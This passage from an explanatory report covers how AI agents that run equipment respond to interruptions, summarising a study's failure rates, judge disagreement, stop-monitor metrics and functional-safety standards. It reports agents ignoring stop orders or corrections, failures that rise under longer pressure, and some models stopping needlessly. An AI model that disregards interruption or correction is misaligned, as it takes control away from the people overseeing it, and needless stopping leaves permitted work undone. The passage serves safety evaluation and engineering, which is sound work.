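The average failure rate was 12.3%, but Llama 3.3 accounts for most of it. Without that model, the average is about 5%. The three rates of zero are good results, but 134 runs without a failure support only an upper limit of about 2.2% on the true failure rate. Each scenario appears twice, so the runs aren't independent, and a more cautious count of 67 would give a limit of 4.4%.

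The two Claude models never ignored an interruption but also stopped needlessly most often. Still, they made at least partial progress in more than half of their tasks, compared with 16.5% for Llama 3.3.

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. On a related test of whether agents accept corrections, Llama 4 Maverick judged 85% of runs unsafe, including 84% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But under their main judge, GPT-5.4, Jia and colleagues list corrections among the types of risk with relatively low failure rates. Both judges found low failure rates for interruptions, which makes that result somewhat more trustworthy. In a check of 160 runs from all types of risk, two people also disagreed with each other 20% of the time.

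Pressure over more turns might produce more failures. Jia and colleagues examined four of the failed interruptions in detail, and in all four the agent first misbehaved in the third or fourth turn. They did not report a longer test of interruptions alone. When they extended 180 scenarios of all types from four turns to ten, for a partly different set of models, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43% to 49%.

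The study's tools only changed values in a program's memory, so a paused vehicle had no momentum and a paused laboratory process did not keep reacting. The study therefore tested whether an agent obeys an order to stop, but not whether a machine would come to rest safely. Jia and colleagues suggest a safeguard that doesn't rely on obedience, in which an interruption disables the tools the agent would use to continue and keeps them disabled until someone clears the interruption.

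### What to report together

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures as evidence for a safety analysis, including interruptibility, the rate of unsafe actions, and whether the agent waits for confirmation. For equipment, the measures also have to cover what happens to the machine. A system that works badly can still score very well on any one of these measures.

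| Measure | What to report | How it can mislead by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | Share of staged hazards that caused no stop, for each condition tested | A monitor that stops everything misses nothing |
| False stops | Number per shift of normal work | A monitor that is switched off causes none |
| Response time | Slowest and typical times from the start of the hazard until the machine is harmless | The average hides the slow cases, and missed hazards have no time at all |
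| Safety of the state reached | Share of stops after which the equipment stayed within its limits for the whole suspension | A tank can be safe at the moment of the stop and overheat an hour later |
| Successful resumption | Share of suspended tasks that continued safely, with the time and human help they needed | A robot that resumes without checking its load succeeds until the load has changed |

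Suppose a monitor detects 98% of hazards. It is in time for 99% of those it detects, the brakes or relays work in 99.6% of those cases, and the resulting state stays safe in 97% of the rest. Each figure seems high, but the chance that all four steps succeed is:

`0.98 × 0.99 × 0.996 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94`

About one hazard in 16 therefore ends badly. Multiplying the percentages is correct here, unlike with the two cameras, because each one counts only the cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. Reporting only the detection rate would suggest one in 50.

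The report should also give the number of trials behind each figure, the test conditions, the faults the engineers injected, and the versions of the agent and the monitor. Without the number of trials, a reader can't tell whether a perfect record covers 10 stops or 3,000.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

International standards for this kind of evidence are still incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment run by AI, and the use of AI to design safety functions.

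A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add the requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, the first part sets them for the same three uses, and engineers are to apply it together with existing safety standards. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026. NVIDIA, which helps lead the work, described the specification that year as "emerging".

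IEC 61508 is under revision. The current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition adds requirements on common-cause failures and on functions that detect faults. It also divides AI software into classes. Roughly, class I is AI that engineers can develop and check with established safety methods, and class II is AI that needs further methods. According to a draft published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies to class I by itself and to class II only with the additional requirements of TS 22440. A large language model is very unlikely to qualify for class I.

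Carmakers have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends the industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, by assigning safety requirements to the AI system as well as to the vehicle's other parts, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025).

For other machines, the best-established approach in 2026 is to let the agent run the equipment and to build the stop function from conventional parts. Engineers can then use existing methods for failure rates, proof tests and safety integrity levels. These methods still require them to identify every hazard that the parts must detect.
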